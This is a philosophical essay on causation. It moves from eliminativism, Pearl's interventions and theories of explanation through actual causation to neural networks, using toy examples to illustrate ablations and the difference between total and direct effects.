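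The observer can still learn a little from the table, assuming that it makes no difference to Y whether X comes on by itself or is switched on by hand. X was on in 500 of the readings, and Y was on in 400 of these. X was off in the other 500, and the observer doesn't know in how many of them Y would have been on if X had been on. It could be none or all of them, so the probability of Y = 1 after switching X on could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Since Y is on half the time without intervention, the observer can't tell whether switching X on would make Y = 1 more or less likely.

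Readings of other quantities sometimes help, though more readings of the same two lamps won't. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a bell usually rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent of each other, but each is associated with the bell. If the bell affected how either coin landed, we would expect the coins to be associated with each other too, so we can infer that the bell affects neither coin. Researchers use such patterns to infer causes from observations alone. But they still need causal assumptions, as in Cartwright's later slogan "No causes in, no causes out", which Eagle quotes. They must assume that associations have causal explanations and that two influences have not cancelled each other out exactly.

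### Replacing one equation

Structural causal models express what differs between the lamps. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed them, and the philosopher James Woodward put similar ideas at the centre of a theory of causation. A model of this kind has a directed equation for each quantity it explains, and some inputs that come from outside. For the lamps, let C be an input that is 1 half the time, and let N (for "noise") be an independent input that is 1 in 20% of cases. If Y responds to X, the equations are

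X ← C

Y ← X if N = 0, and 1 − X if N = 1.

If X responds to Y, they are

Y ← C

X ← Y if N = 0, and 1 − Y if N = 1.

And if C is a timer that controls both lamps, they are

X ← C

Y ← C if N = 0, and 1 − C if N = 1.

Switching X on by hand is an intervention, which the model represents by replacing the equation for X with X ← 1. The equation for Y stays the same. If that equation contains X, Y is now 1 whenever N = 0, which is 80% of the time; otherwise, Y does not change.

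Pearl writes P(Y = 1 | X = 1) for the probability that Y is on when an observer finds X on, which is 0.8 in all three models. With his do-operator, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that Y is on after someone has replaced X's equation with X ← 1. It is 0.8 in the model where Y responds to X and 0.5 in the other two. Economists had similar ideas earlier. In the 1940s, Trygve Haavelmo treated an economic equation as a description of an experiment an economist has in mind, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold "wiped out" equations to represent somebody fixing a price.

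For Woodward, an intervention on X must take over control from whatever usually determines X, must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and must be independent of Y's other causes. For example, a person who switches X on only after seeing Y come on is not intervening in this sense. Ismael, in *Causation in a Physical World*, explains that people can meet such conditions in practice, even though no quantity is ever free of all causes, by using a coin or a random-number generator to set the quantity. The observer could toss a coin every minute, switch X on for heads and off for tails, and count how often Y matches. Eighty matches in every hundred would show that Y responds to X, whereas fifty would show no response.

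The calculation also assumes that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Philosophers call this assumption modularity, and it can fail. In the row of heated bodies that illustrated Mach's view, packing ice around K cools it without changing the equations for S, A and B. Chilling the whole room also cools K, but it changes those three equations too. Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that the assumption generally fails. If she is right, people can't safely use the do-operator on a system until they have checked that its parts are separable.

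In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl discusses Hernán and Taubman's argument that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality, because losing weight by dieting may change the risk of death by a different amount from losing it by exercise. Pearl uses the do-operator to mean "holding a variable constant", so the operator can be applied to body weight without naming a diet or an exercise programme. This may be useful for describing how the body works, but a person choosing an action can't set their weight directly and needs to know how dieting and exercise would each affect them.

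### An exact equation leaves the same gap

Different causes can fit the same equation even when it is exact, so the puzzle about the lamps doesn't depend on their imperfect match. The gas equation was exact and fitted both directions, and an equation such as Y = 2X can also hold because of a common cause. When Y = 2X describes a spring scale that stretches Y centimetres with X kilograms of apples in its pan, the apples cause the stretch. Adding 2 kilograms to a pan that holds 3 increases the stretch from 6 centimetres to 10. Pulling the spring down to 10 centimetres by hand doesn't add apples to the pan, so the directed equation is Y ← 2X.

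With a stiffer spring, each kilogram might add only half a centimetre. If X is now the stretch and Y the weight, Y = 2X is still true, but the directed equation is X ← Y/2. X and Y could also be the numbers on a shop scale's two displays, which show the weight in kilograms and the price at £2 a kilogram, with one sensor controlling both. Suppose that X is 3 and Y is 6 in each case, and somebody sets X to 5 without touching anything else. Y becomes 10 on the first spring scale. It stays at 6 on the stiffer one, because pulling the spring doesn't add weight, and on the shop scale, because changing one display doesn't change the other.

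All three records would form the same perfect straight line. So Pearson's limiting case, where each row of the table has only one occupied cell, is no better for choosing actions than a table with many exceptions.

### Can a fuller physical description do the job?

According to *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature* (2022), the philosopher Hartry Field has suggested that the central problem in the metaphysics of causation is how to reconcile Russell with Cartwright. If both are right, either physics leaves something out or people must choose their actions using a concept that physics gives them no reason to believe in.

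The eliminativist's best reply is that Cartwright's examples contain too little physics. The observer's table covers two lamps but not the sensor, the wires or the hand on the switch. If we add these and the equations they obey, we can calculate what Y will do when the hand moves. Similarly, a complete physical description of a teacher signing an insurance policy would show that the signature makes no difference to her arteries.

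Ismael's account supports this reply up to a point. People learn how a wire or a spring behaves by isolating it in a laboratory and testing it in different arrangements, and physicists build up the laws of a large system from the laws of its parts. Someone who knows how the parts behave can work out what would happen in a new arrangement, such as one in which a hand replaces a sensor. On Ismael's view, causal information seems to be missing from physics only because philosophers look at global laws, which relate one state of the whole world to another, and ignore the laws of the parts. She accepts that in some very simple imaginary worlds, nobody could recover the laws of the parts from the global laws.

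Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, answers Cartwright with one of her own later ideas, the nomological machine, which is a stable arrangement of parts that produces regular behaviour. Hoefer argues that we can make sense of effective strategies using such machines, without assuming that causal laws are a basic part of the world. This seems right for the lamps, because once we know how the parts behave and how they are connected, there is no further causal law to discover.

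Eagle is more doubtful because of outside interference, which Russell illustrated with an earthquake. Mosquito nets are effective against malaria, but something could always make a hole in the net. The laws of physics don't imply that this is unlikely, so to assume that it is, people need a probability distribution over the surroundings, which they have to get from somewhere other than those laws. Specifying the surroundings completely would avoid the problem, but it would also settle whether anyone will hang up the net, and Eagle thinks there would then be nothing left to deliberate about.

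Pearl made a similar point in the epilogue to his book *Causality* (reproduced in Quotables, 2018). He imagined Russell objecting that there is only one model of the world, made up of all the equations of physics, so nobody can compare models that are missing different equations. Pearl agreed that if the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". The hand that switches on lamp X then has its own equation, and there is nobody outside the model to replace that equation. But he added that scientists rarely study the entire universe. They pick out a piece of it and treat the rest as background, which lets them talk about interventions from outside that piece.

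An eliminativist can accept Pearl's remark and still defend much of the reply. Two complete states of the universe could be the same at this moment except that in one the hand is about to press the switch. The same equations give the later history of each state, so we can check whether lamp Y comes on in one and not the other without deleting an equation or breaking a law. In principle, we can therefore use physics to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones, and Cartwright was wrong if she meant that this requires causal laws in addition to physical ones.

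But, as with the two gravitating masses, the equations don't determine which states to compare. If X responds to Y, then when X is about to come on in the usual way, Y is normally on too. Comparing that state with one in which both lamps are off would make X seem worth switching on. The comparison is a good guide to action only if we change the hand and nothing else at the moment of action, then work out what follows forwards in time. An eliminativist who follows this rule has described an intervention without using the word. The rule seems to belong to the standpoint of someone deciding what to do, and it is not one of the laws of physics.

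Van't Hoff's decision theory for eliminativists relies on what would happen if a person acted in a certain way. According to Eagle, it requires a way of grouping exact physical states into large-scale ones, a probability for each exact state, and a measure of how similar possible worlds are to one another. To work out how likely someone's clothes would be to get soaked by rain if they opened an umbrella, we take the probability in the most similar world where they open it. Eagle objects that none of the three ingredients is part of basic physics. This counts against an eliminativist who promised to use nothing but physics, but less against van't Hoff, who denies only that there are causal relations. Her theory still depends heavily on the similarity measure, which has to favour worlds where the sky is as it was and only the umbrella is different.

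Some philosophers who are not eliminativists also think people should choose by comparing what would happen under each option. Hedden (2022), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that this gives better advice than looking for causes. Suppose two doctors each give a poisoned patient a full dose of the antidote at the same time. Each injection may count as a cause of the recovery, but neither doctor made a difference to it, and the difference is what matters to a doctor deciding whether to inject. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the two approaches are the same, and that the earliest versions of causal decision theory hardly mentioned causation.

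The theory, whatever we call it, must not recommend switching on lamp X merely because Y would probably be the reason X was on. Eagle notes that ruling out such reasoning arguably requires causal information.

### Whether directed equations are causal claims

Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, tries to define directed equations without using any causal notion. Critics often call Pearl's models circular because their definition relies on interventions, and to intervene is to cause something. Miao starts instead from a set of possible worlds, each of which is a complete list of values. One quantity influences another if, throughout the set, each value of the first occurs with exactly one value of the second. An intervention is treated as another input. The ordinary rule applies when this input is blank, as it usually is, but when it has a value, that value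 replaces the rule's result. If this works, Mach was right that functions can replace causes.

Miao traces the direction of causation to the fact that many functions can't be reversed, since different causes may have the same effect. But Y = 2X can be reversed, and Miao accepts that different models may fit the same set of worlds. Miao proposes adding more quantities. Suppose a thermometer always shows a room's temperature, so that the reading and the temperature are each a function of the other. If we then add worlds in which somebody has put the thermometer in cold water, the reading in those worlds is low whether the room is hot or cold. We can no longer work out the room's temperature from the reading, even if we know about the water, but we can still work out the reading from the room's temperature and whether the thermometer is in the water. The causal arrow should therefore point from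 the temperature to the reading.

This method is sound and is stated without causal terms. It works because the longer list covers what happens when somebody interferes with the thermometer. Miao also relies on what happens under interference when answering an objection. The objection is that in a university database, every student number belongs to one student, so the student's name is a function of the number, but changing the number doesn't change the name. Miao replies that if we allowed arbitrary changes, two students could have the same number, and the name would no longer be a function of it. So a function must still hold under arbitrary changes to its input to count as causal, which is very close to what Pearl and Woodward require.

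Even a list that covers interference may not settle the direction of causation. On the first spring scale, let D be the length to which someone pulls the spring by hand, or blank if nobody pulls. When D is blank, the stretch in centimetres is twice the weight in kilograms. Otherwise, the stretch equals D, whatever the weight. Now suppose instead that nobody ever pulls the spring but it sometimes sticks, and that D is the reading on an electronic display. The display shows the actual stretch whenever the spring has stuck, and occasionally for a test, but is otherwise blank. The possible combinations of weight, stretch and D can be exactly the same as before. Yet pulling the spring to 10 centimetres changes the stretch, while making the display show 10 does not.

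An eliminativist can add worlds in which somebody tampers with the display, and these would distinguish it from the hand. But the same doubt can then arise about the quantity that represents the tampering. In practice, people stop at something they know how to do, such as pulling a spring, and treat it as an input without deriving its role from the list.

A directed equation is therefore a dependence description, since anyone can write it down and use it without the word "cause". It also contains information beyond the values it relates. Y ← 2X and X ← Y/2 match the same weights with the same stretches, but only one of them is true of the first spring scale. Miao similarly counts "cancer causes smoking" as a causal model that happens to be incorrect. A directed equation can fit all the observed values and still be incorrect, because someone who acted on it would get the wrong result. Cartwright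 wanted causal laws for choosing actions that work, so people who choose their actions by directed equations are still using the notion of cause, even if they avoid the word.

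## Explaining an outcome and saying what was responsible for it

People also look for causes when it is too late to change the outcome. Palaeontologists want to know why the dinosaurs died out, and the owner of a broken window may want to know who broke it long after replacing the glass. An eliminativist might expect these tasks to be easier than choosing actions, because once everything has happened, there seems to be no need to work out what an intervention would do. A full record of the facts, together with the laws, might be enough.

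### Hempel's deductions and the flagpole

Carl Hempel developed the most influential account of explanation along these lines. In 1948, he and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain a fact is to deduce it from true statements, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, we can deduce that a gas expanded from the fact that it got hotter at constant pressure and the law that gases expand when this happens. We can also deduce that a man was bald if he was on the Greensbury School Board in 1964 and everyone on the board that year was bald. But the generalization about the board would be true only by accident, so the deduction explains nothing. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to define the difference between laws and accidental generalizations.

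According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel thought that an explanation helps us understand an event by showing that we should have expected it. He allowed causal statements, but held that someone who says "my knee hit the desk and caused the inkwell to tip over" is tacitly claiming that a law connects such knocks with such spills. Without this law, he thought, the sentence would describe only a sequence of events. If he was right, laws and facts together can explain whatever causal statements explain.

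The standard objection concerns a flagpole. A vertical pole 10 metres high stands on level ground, with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines,

shadow = height / tan(angle of the sun).

Since tan 45° is 1, the shadow is 10 metres long. Someone who had measured only the shadow could use the same equation to deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions, but only the first is an explanation. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, whereas to explain the pole's height we would have to find out who put it up and why.

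Wesley Salmon added a case in which the premises are irrelevant. John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, no man who does so becomes pregnant, and therefore Jones doesn't become pregnant. In 1971, Salmon proposed that explanations should instead list the factors that change an outcome's probability. This excludes the pills, because Jones's probability of becoming pregnant is zero with or without them. It doesn't solve the flagpole problem, because learning the shadow's length changes the probabilities for the pole's height just as much as learning the height changes those for the shadow's length.

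### Why the shadow doesn't explain the pole

Bas van Fraassen argued that the direction of explanation depends on what the person asking wants to know. In 1980, he described an explanation as an answer to a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and held that context determines both the alternatives and the kind of answer that is relevant. Someone who asks why a conductor in a power station is warped may want to know what bent it, or what purpose its shape serves. Van Fraassen also told a story about a tower designed to cast a shadow of a certain length, and suggested that in this context the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

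Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's desire for such a shadow explains the height. This seems right, since the tower would have been just as high if a taller building next door had kept it from ever casting a shadow. They also complained that van Fraassen put no limits on relevance, so an astrologer could explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen could exclude astrology by appealing to current science. But scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true and disagree about whether it explains something, and his account gives them no way to settle that.

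Kitcher's own account is closer to Mach's economy of thought. He held that scientists explain things by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and that judgements about causes come from this effort. With one pattern, scientists derive an object's size from its origin and later history, which works for flagpoles, mountains and stars. If they added a second pattern that derived sizes from shadows, they would reach no new conclusions, and if they used it instead of the first, they would lose many, because many objects cast no suitable shadow. Kitcher concluded that scientists should keep the first pattern and reject the second.

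If this worked in general, Mach could get the direction of explanation from economy alone. But Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that astronomers can derive the planets' present positions from their future ones with the same kind of argument they use for prediction. The two patterns of argument are equally economical and cover the same facts, yet most people think that only the earlier positions explain the later ones. Kitcher could have agreed with Russell that physics contains no such difference, but that would have meant rejecting the ordinary judgements about causes that he had set out to account for.

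Woodward's answer, as Franklin-Hall (2016) summarises it in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, is that explaining an outcome means at least giving information about its causes, and that two features are causally related if, in some circumstances, a possible intervention on one changes the other. Adding 2 metres to the pole lengthens the shadow to 12 metres. Shining a lamp on the last 2 metres of the shadow shortens it to 8 metres but doesn't change the pole's height. The equation for the shadow is therefore directed, with the shadow on the left.

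On Woodward's view, an explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened in other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a falling body. Galileo's law v = gt gives a speed of 9.8 metres a second after one second. With Newton's law of gravitation we can also work out how that speed depends on the earth's mass and on the distance from its centre. At twice the distance, the body would reach only about 2.5 metres a second in the same time. Covering more facts doesn't by itself make an explanation deeper. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law for gases with the word "and" gives a statement about both falling bodies and gases, but it explains the pressure of a gas no better than Boyle's law does alone.

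Woodward's answer is the best of these, and it relies on the same directed equations that people need for choosing actions. If eliminativists still insist that we understand a fact as soon as we can deduce it, they must accept that a rash explains a measles infection just as well as the infection explains the rash, whenever a doctor can reliably infer each from the other.

### Explanations that don't depend on causes

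Mathematical explanations give Clifford and Mach more support. A mother with 23 strawberries and three children fails to share the strawberries equally among the children without cutting any. In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) explains her failure by the fact that 23 is not divisible by 3.

Another of Lange's examples is Königsberg, where in 1735 seven bridges connected four areas of land. Nobody could walk through the town and cross every bridge exactly once, and Leonhard Euler showed why. Each time walkers pass through an area, they use two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends, so there can be at most two such areas. Königsberg had four: one had five bridges and the others had three each.

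Lange thinks these explanations differ from causal ones because the mother's failure was more inevitable than any causal law could make it. Even if the laws governing strawberries had been different, 23 of them would not have divided equally among three children. The use of mathematics can't be the difference, since many causal explanations use it too. These explanations may also mention causes, since the number of strawberries is presumably among the causes of her failure.

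It isn't always clear whether an explanation is of this kind. In an example from Peter Lipton, someone throws a bundle of sticks into the air so that they spin and tumble, and a snapshot shows many more near the horizontal than near the vertical. There are more ways for a stick to be near the horizontal, since half of all possible directions are within 30 degrees of the horizontal and only about 13% are within 30 degrees of the vertical. But Lange points out that if all the sticks were spinning steadily about horizontal axes, they would be vertical as often as horizontal. The explanation may therefore depend on the causal fact that neither the throw nor the air favours any direction.

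Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, argue that Lange's examples have the same problem as the flagpole. Suppose Mary has shared her strawberries equally among her three children. We can deduce that she did not have 23, since 23 is not divisible by 3. Similarly, if Marta has crossed every bridge in her town exactly once, then at most two areas of the town have an odd number of bridges. These deductions use the same mathematics as Lange's, but nobody thinks Marta's walk explains the layout of the bridges. Craver and Povich conclude that the direction of explanation comes from natural facts, such as the fact that the children's portions come from Mary's pile. Lange could reply that when we ask why the mother failed, we treat the 23 strawberries as part of the task, but Craver and Povich think we could treat the equal portions the same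 way.

Reutlinger and Saatsi recall in their *Introduction to Explanation Beyond Causation* (2017) that Salmon came to think different accounts of explanation could coexist peacefully. They are among the philosophers who have looked for something that causal and mathematical explanations share. These philosophers propose that explanations show what an outcome depends on, and that causal dependence is only one kind. For example, with 24 strawberries, the mother would have succeeded in dividing them evenly among her three children. If any one of Königsberg's bridges had been missing, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible.

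Woodward also allows for non-causal dependence. People can move a bridge, but the connection between the layout and the possibility of the walk is mathematical. In other cases, nobody can change the explaining factor, such as the number of dimensions of space. On natural assumptions, planets can have stable orbits in three dimensions but not in more. Michael Strevens disagrees about Königsberg, arguing that the layout limits where walkers can go, so Euler was describing causes abstractly. This argument is harder to make about the strawberries, because the indivisibility of 23 is not a structure that obstructs anyone.

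Clifford and Mach were therefore probably right that people can explain some facts without looking for causes, and Mach may have been right that dependence is the more general notion. But many of the best examples explain why something is impossible. Arithmetic explains why the mother couldn't divide 23 strawberries equally, but not why she gave the two left over to the youngest child. The examples also give little support to the idea that symmetric equations can explain facts, since we still have to know that whether the walk is possible depends on the bridges, and not the reverse.

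### Two stones and one bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and a tenth of a second later Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw is the actual cause, meaning the particular event that brought about this outcome. Knowing that stones break bottles isn't enough to identify whose stone broke this one.

Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act, a test based on Hume's second definition of a cause. This test fails if Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's shatters it first. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's stone would have shattered the bottle, so by this test neither throw was a cause. Philosophers call this situation pre-emption, because one potential cause produces the effect before another can.

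We could describe the outcome more exactly. Suppose Suzy's stone shattered the bottle one second after noon. Without her throw, the bottle would have shattered 1.1 seconds after noon, and we might call that a different event. But then a breeze that delayed her stone by a thousandth of a second would also count as a cause of the shattering.

Salmon later tried to identify causes by tracing physical processes. A moving stone can carry a mark, such as a smear of chalk, from one place to another, but a change to a moving shadow doesn't travel with it. If both children had chalked their stones, only Suzy's chalk would be on the broken glass. This method identifies the right thrower, but it doesn't work for people who are responsible because they failed to act. No process connects the absence of Mill's sentinel with the surprise attack on the army.

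Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, start from a definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005, which uses directed equations. For the bottle, these could be:

Suzy's stone hits ← Suzy throws

Billy's stone hits ← Billy throws, and Suzy's stone doesn't hit

The bottle shatters ← Suzy's stone hits, or Billy's stone hits

To test Suzy's throw, we keep fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit and take away her throw. The bottle now survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw would make a difference only if we took away Suzy's. Halpern and Pearl allow that change only if the bottle would still shatter with Billy throwing, even when we keep the later steps in his chain as they actually were. But if we take away Suzy's throw and keep fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit, the bottle survives, so his throw was not a cause.

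The model gives this result only if it includes whether each stone hits the bottle. If its only equation is that the bottle shatters when either child throws, the children are interchangeable and both throws count as causes. But the difference between Suzy and Billy is physical, and an eliminativist with a film of the event can point to the stone that touched the glass.

### The same equation for a fire and an antidote

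Now suppose that lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and that either would have been enough to start a fire. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, we have

fire ← max(lightning, match),

where max means the larger of the two values. The forest would have burned without the lightning, and it would have burned without the match. But if we suppose that there was no match, the fire depends on the lightning, and the reverse is also true. Halpern and Pearl's definition therefore counts both as causes, which seems reasonable.

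In another example, an assassin changes his mind at the last moment and doesn't poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the man drinks the coffee and survives. The equation is

survival ← max(no poison, antidote).

Both values on the right are again 1. Only the labels have changed, so a definition that uses only the equations and the values must treat the antidote like the match. Yet most people say the antidote didn't cause the man to survive. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that any definition of actual cause must involve more than the equations.

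A case of pre-emption can also have equations of the same form as a case that most people judge differently. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink and the victim dies, but a backup would have poisoned it if the first assassin had not. If we keep the backup's inaction fixed and take away the first assassin's poison, the victim lives. Now suppose two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a murder. One puts an antidote into a drink, and the other waits until it is there before adding poison. The man who drinks the harmless mixture lives, but if we keep the poison fixed and take away the antidote, he dies. Most people, though not all, deny that the antidote prevented a death, since there would have been no poison without it.

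### Defaults and norms

Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argued that these models leave out the difference between a system's default state and departures from it. Hitchcock (2009), in an article with the same title, answered Hall's criticisms and gave counterexamples to Hall's theory, although he has used defaults himself. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern showed how to add defaults to the 2005 definition.

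In their joint paper, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are, where "normal" can mean usual, permitted, or working as it should. To show that something was a cause, we need a situation in which changing it changes the outcome, and that situation must be at least as normal as the actual one. For the fire, we can use a situation with no lightning and no match, which is more normal than one with both. For the coffee, we need a situation with poison and no antidote. This is more normal in lacking the antidote but less normal in containing poison, and Halpern and Hitchcock leave such mixed cases unranked unless there is a special reason to rank them. The antidote therefore does not count as a cause.

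The ranking can also account for disagreements. A homeowner goes on holiday, the weather is hot and dry, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and the flowers die. Some philosophers say that only the weather was a cause, others include the neighbour's failure to water them, and others give such omissions a secondary status. They all agree that the flowers would have lived if it had rained or if the neighbour had watered them, so the equations can't settle the dispute. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people who disagree in this way are using different rankings.

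They also cite psychological experiments showing that people are more likely to judge that an action caused an outcome if they think the action was morally wrong, or if it violated a policy. Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe found a similar effect for things that don't function as they should.

### Is the missing ingredient in the world?

All this fits Mach's remark that people pick out the salient features of an event as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock partly agree. They think that once we have chosen suitable quantities, there is an objective fact about which directed equations are correct, but that naming an actual cause means assigning responsibility after the event. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people usually do this to find something to correct. That would explain why people blame a forest fire on an arsonist's match and not on the oxygen in the air.

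But norms don't seem to be the right solution for the antidote. Imagine a palace where somebody poisons nearly every cup of coffee and antidotes are rare. Poison without an antidote would then be more normal than what actually happened, so on Halpern and Hitchcock's test the antidote would be a cause of the man's survival. Yet there was still no poison in his cup. What matters is surely whether the antidote neutralised anything, and we can add this to the model:

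Poison neutralised ← there is poison, and there is an antidote

The man survives ← there is no poison, or the poison is neutralised

The antidote would make a difference only if we put poison in the cup. But the antidote neutralised nothing, and if we keep that fixed when we add the poison, the man dies. Halpern and Pearl's original definition now excludes the antidote for the same reason that it excluded Billy's throw, without needing norms. If we add similar steps to the model of the forest fire, the lightning and the match are both still causes, because each set something alight. The two cases shared an equation only because the description left out what happened in between.

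More detail doesn't help with the case of the two dishonest bodyguards. Their antidote neutralised poison, but people can agree about everything that happened in the glass and still disagree about whether the antidote prevented a death. Those who deny that it did are probably comparing what happened with a situation in which both bodyguards did nothing, and no fact about the glass makes that the right comparison.

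The flowers are an even clearer case. Neither the neighbour nor anyone else in the street watered them. If only the neighbour had promised to, most people would hold only her responsible, even if everyone in the street had a watering can and was at home all week. Mach's remark is correct here but wrong about the bottle, since no change in anyone's interests would make Billy's stone the one that hit it. A court could reach a verdict about the flowers without using the word "cause", by using a directed equation for how they depend on water and a record of who had promised to water them.

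## A neural network as a system whose equations are fully known

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern language models, has a finite list of equations, and the people who run it have the whole list. An eliminativist therefore can't say that a description of the network failed because it was incomplete. They can usually say this about other systems, since nobody can write down every equation for a forest fire or a poisoned drink.

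### From words to a prediction

A neural network is a long calculation that turns some numbers into others. Many of its steps are neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number, called a weight, then adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a neuron uses ReLU and has weights of 2 and −1. If it receives 3 and 4, it gives 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so it gives 0. These results are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with the numbers the neuron receives.

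A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random ones and adjusts them repeatedly so that the outputs come closer to the right answers for a large collection of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. The lists then go through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them:

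new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each list may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token's list to another's. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, a head might copy something about the tower into the list for "in". After the last layer, the network turns that list into a score for every token that could come next, and the scores into probabilities.

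Saying that a component caused an output means, roughly, that the output would have been different if somebody had set the component's activation to another value and let the rest of the calculation run as usual. The component may be a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the activations, and researchers disagree about which to choose. Such a claim is about a particular input, and it can also depend on the replacement value.

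### Why networks are a strong test

Clifford doubted that anybody knew a law of nature to be exact in the mathematician's sense. The equations of a network are exact because they define the network. Computers round their results, but rounding follows rules too. (On some hardware the last digits vary between runs because the order of the additions varies. Engineers can prevent this, usually at some cost in speed.)

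Unless the hardware fails, only the weights and the input affect the result of a neural network's calculation, so nothing inside it corresponds to Russell's earthquake, which could always upset the ticket machine. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that for a given input and a given intervention, the activations and the output are always the same. Language models often pick the next token at random, but only after the network has calculated the probabilities.

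Neural networks also avoid the objection to causation that Mach raised in his 1882 address, *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, that nature exists only once and so the same circumstances never recur. In a network, they recur whenever somebody runs the same weights on the same input again. A researcher who copies a network and changes one activation in the copy has something very like the second universe that Mach said we lack.

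McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that studying a neural network is almost the opposite of ordinary causal research. Researchers usually have to guess at the causal model, and can measure only a few quantities and make only a few interventions. With a network, they know the whole causal model, including every parameter, can read every value at once, and can perform long chains of interventions quickly.

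A neural network is therefore a favourable test case for Clifford and Mach. If exact equations can't replace causal claims about a network, they are unlikely to replace causal claims about the weather. Success with a network would be weaker evidence about other systems, since hardly any of them are as easy to copy and rerun.

### Two networks that compute the same function

There are three ways to describe a network. Its input-output function gives the output for every possible input, but not the steps in between. A record of its activations lists the value of every component on a set of inputs, which shows how those values are associated. Its layer-by-layer equations give the calculation of each activation from earlier ones.

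Two very small networks show how much these descriptions differ. Network A has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − h₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Network B has one:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

y = h₁

In network A, if x is 1, h₁ is 1, h₂ is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and y is 1. If x is −2, both neurons and the output are 0. For every other input, h₂ is also 0, and both networks compute y = ReLU(x).

Suppose x is 1 and we set h₁ to 0. This is an ablation, an intervention that removes a component's contribution. In B, the output falls to 0. In A, h₂ becomes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so the output is still 1. We can't predict the ablation's effect from the input-output function alone, because both networks have the same one.

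A record of activations from network A might look like this:

| x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

B's record has no column for h₂, but we can add one by giving B a second neuron, h₂, whose incoming weights are all 0, and letting y be h₁ + h₂. This neuron is always 0, even after we ablate h₁, so B behaves as before. The two records are now identical for every possible input. An observer with either record would see that y is 0 whenever h₁ is 0, and would probably expect ablating h₁ to bring y down to 0, which happens in B but not in A.

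The observer is in the same position as someone with a table of readings from two lamps, except that this table has no errors and can be as long as we like. Adding runs with ablations would settle the matter, but the record would then no longer be of the network's normal operation, and somebody would have had to carry out the interventions.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when someone sets the component to a new value and recomputes all the later steps. At x = 1, the total effect of ablating h₁ is 1 − 1 = 0 in A and 0 − 1 = −1 in B.

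To find the direct effect, we change the component and hold all the others at their values from the normal run. In A, setting h₁ to 0 while keeping h₂ at 0 gives an output of 0, so the direct effect is −1, the same as in B.

The difference between the total and direct effects comes from h₂. If we leave h₁ at 1 and set h₂ to 1, the value it takes after the ablation, the output rises from 1 to 2. This increase of 1 is the indirect effect. Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect (−1 + 1 = 0), but they don't always do so when components interact in more complicated ways.

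Network A closely resembles a toy model that McGrath and colleagues use to show how a network can compensate for an ablation, as some language models do. They also describe a model in which a later component erases what an earlier one has added. We can build one with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(h₁) and y = h₁ − h₂, so that the output is always 0. At x = 1, ablating h₁ has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −1, as in A. But in A the first neuron supplied the whole output, whereas here the second neuron cancelled everything the first supplied. So even if we know both effects, we can't tell what a component was doing.

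By the test that courts often use, h₁ did not cause the output of 1 in network A, since the output would have been 1 without it. By Halpern and Pearl's definition, h₁ was a cause, because we may hold h₂ at its actual value of 0, and the output would then not have been 1 without h₁. The case of Suzy and Billy has the same structure. Mueller (2024) makes this comparison in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* for components that become important only after researchers have ablated others.

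An engineer who wants to know whether it is safe to delete h₁ needs the total effect, while someone who wants to know where the 1 came from needs the direct effect.

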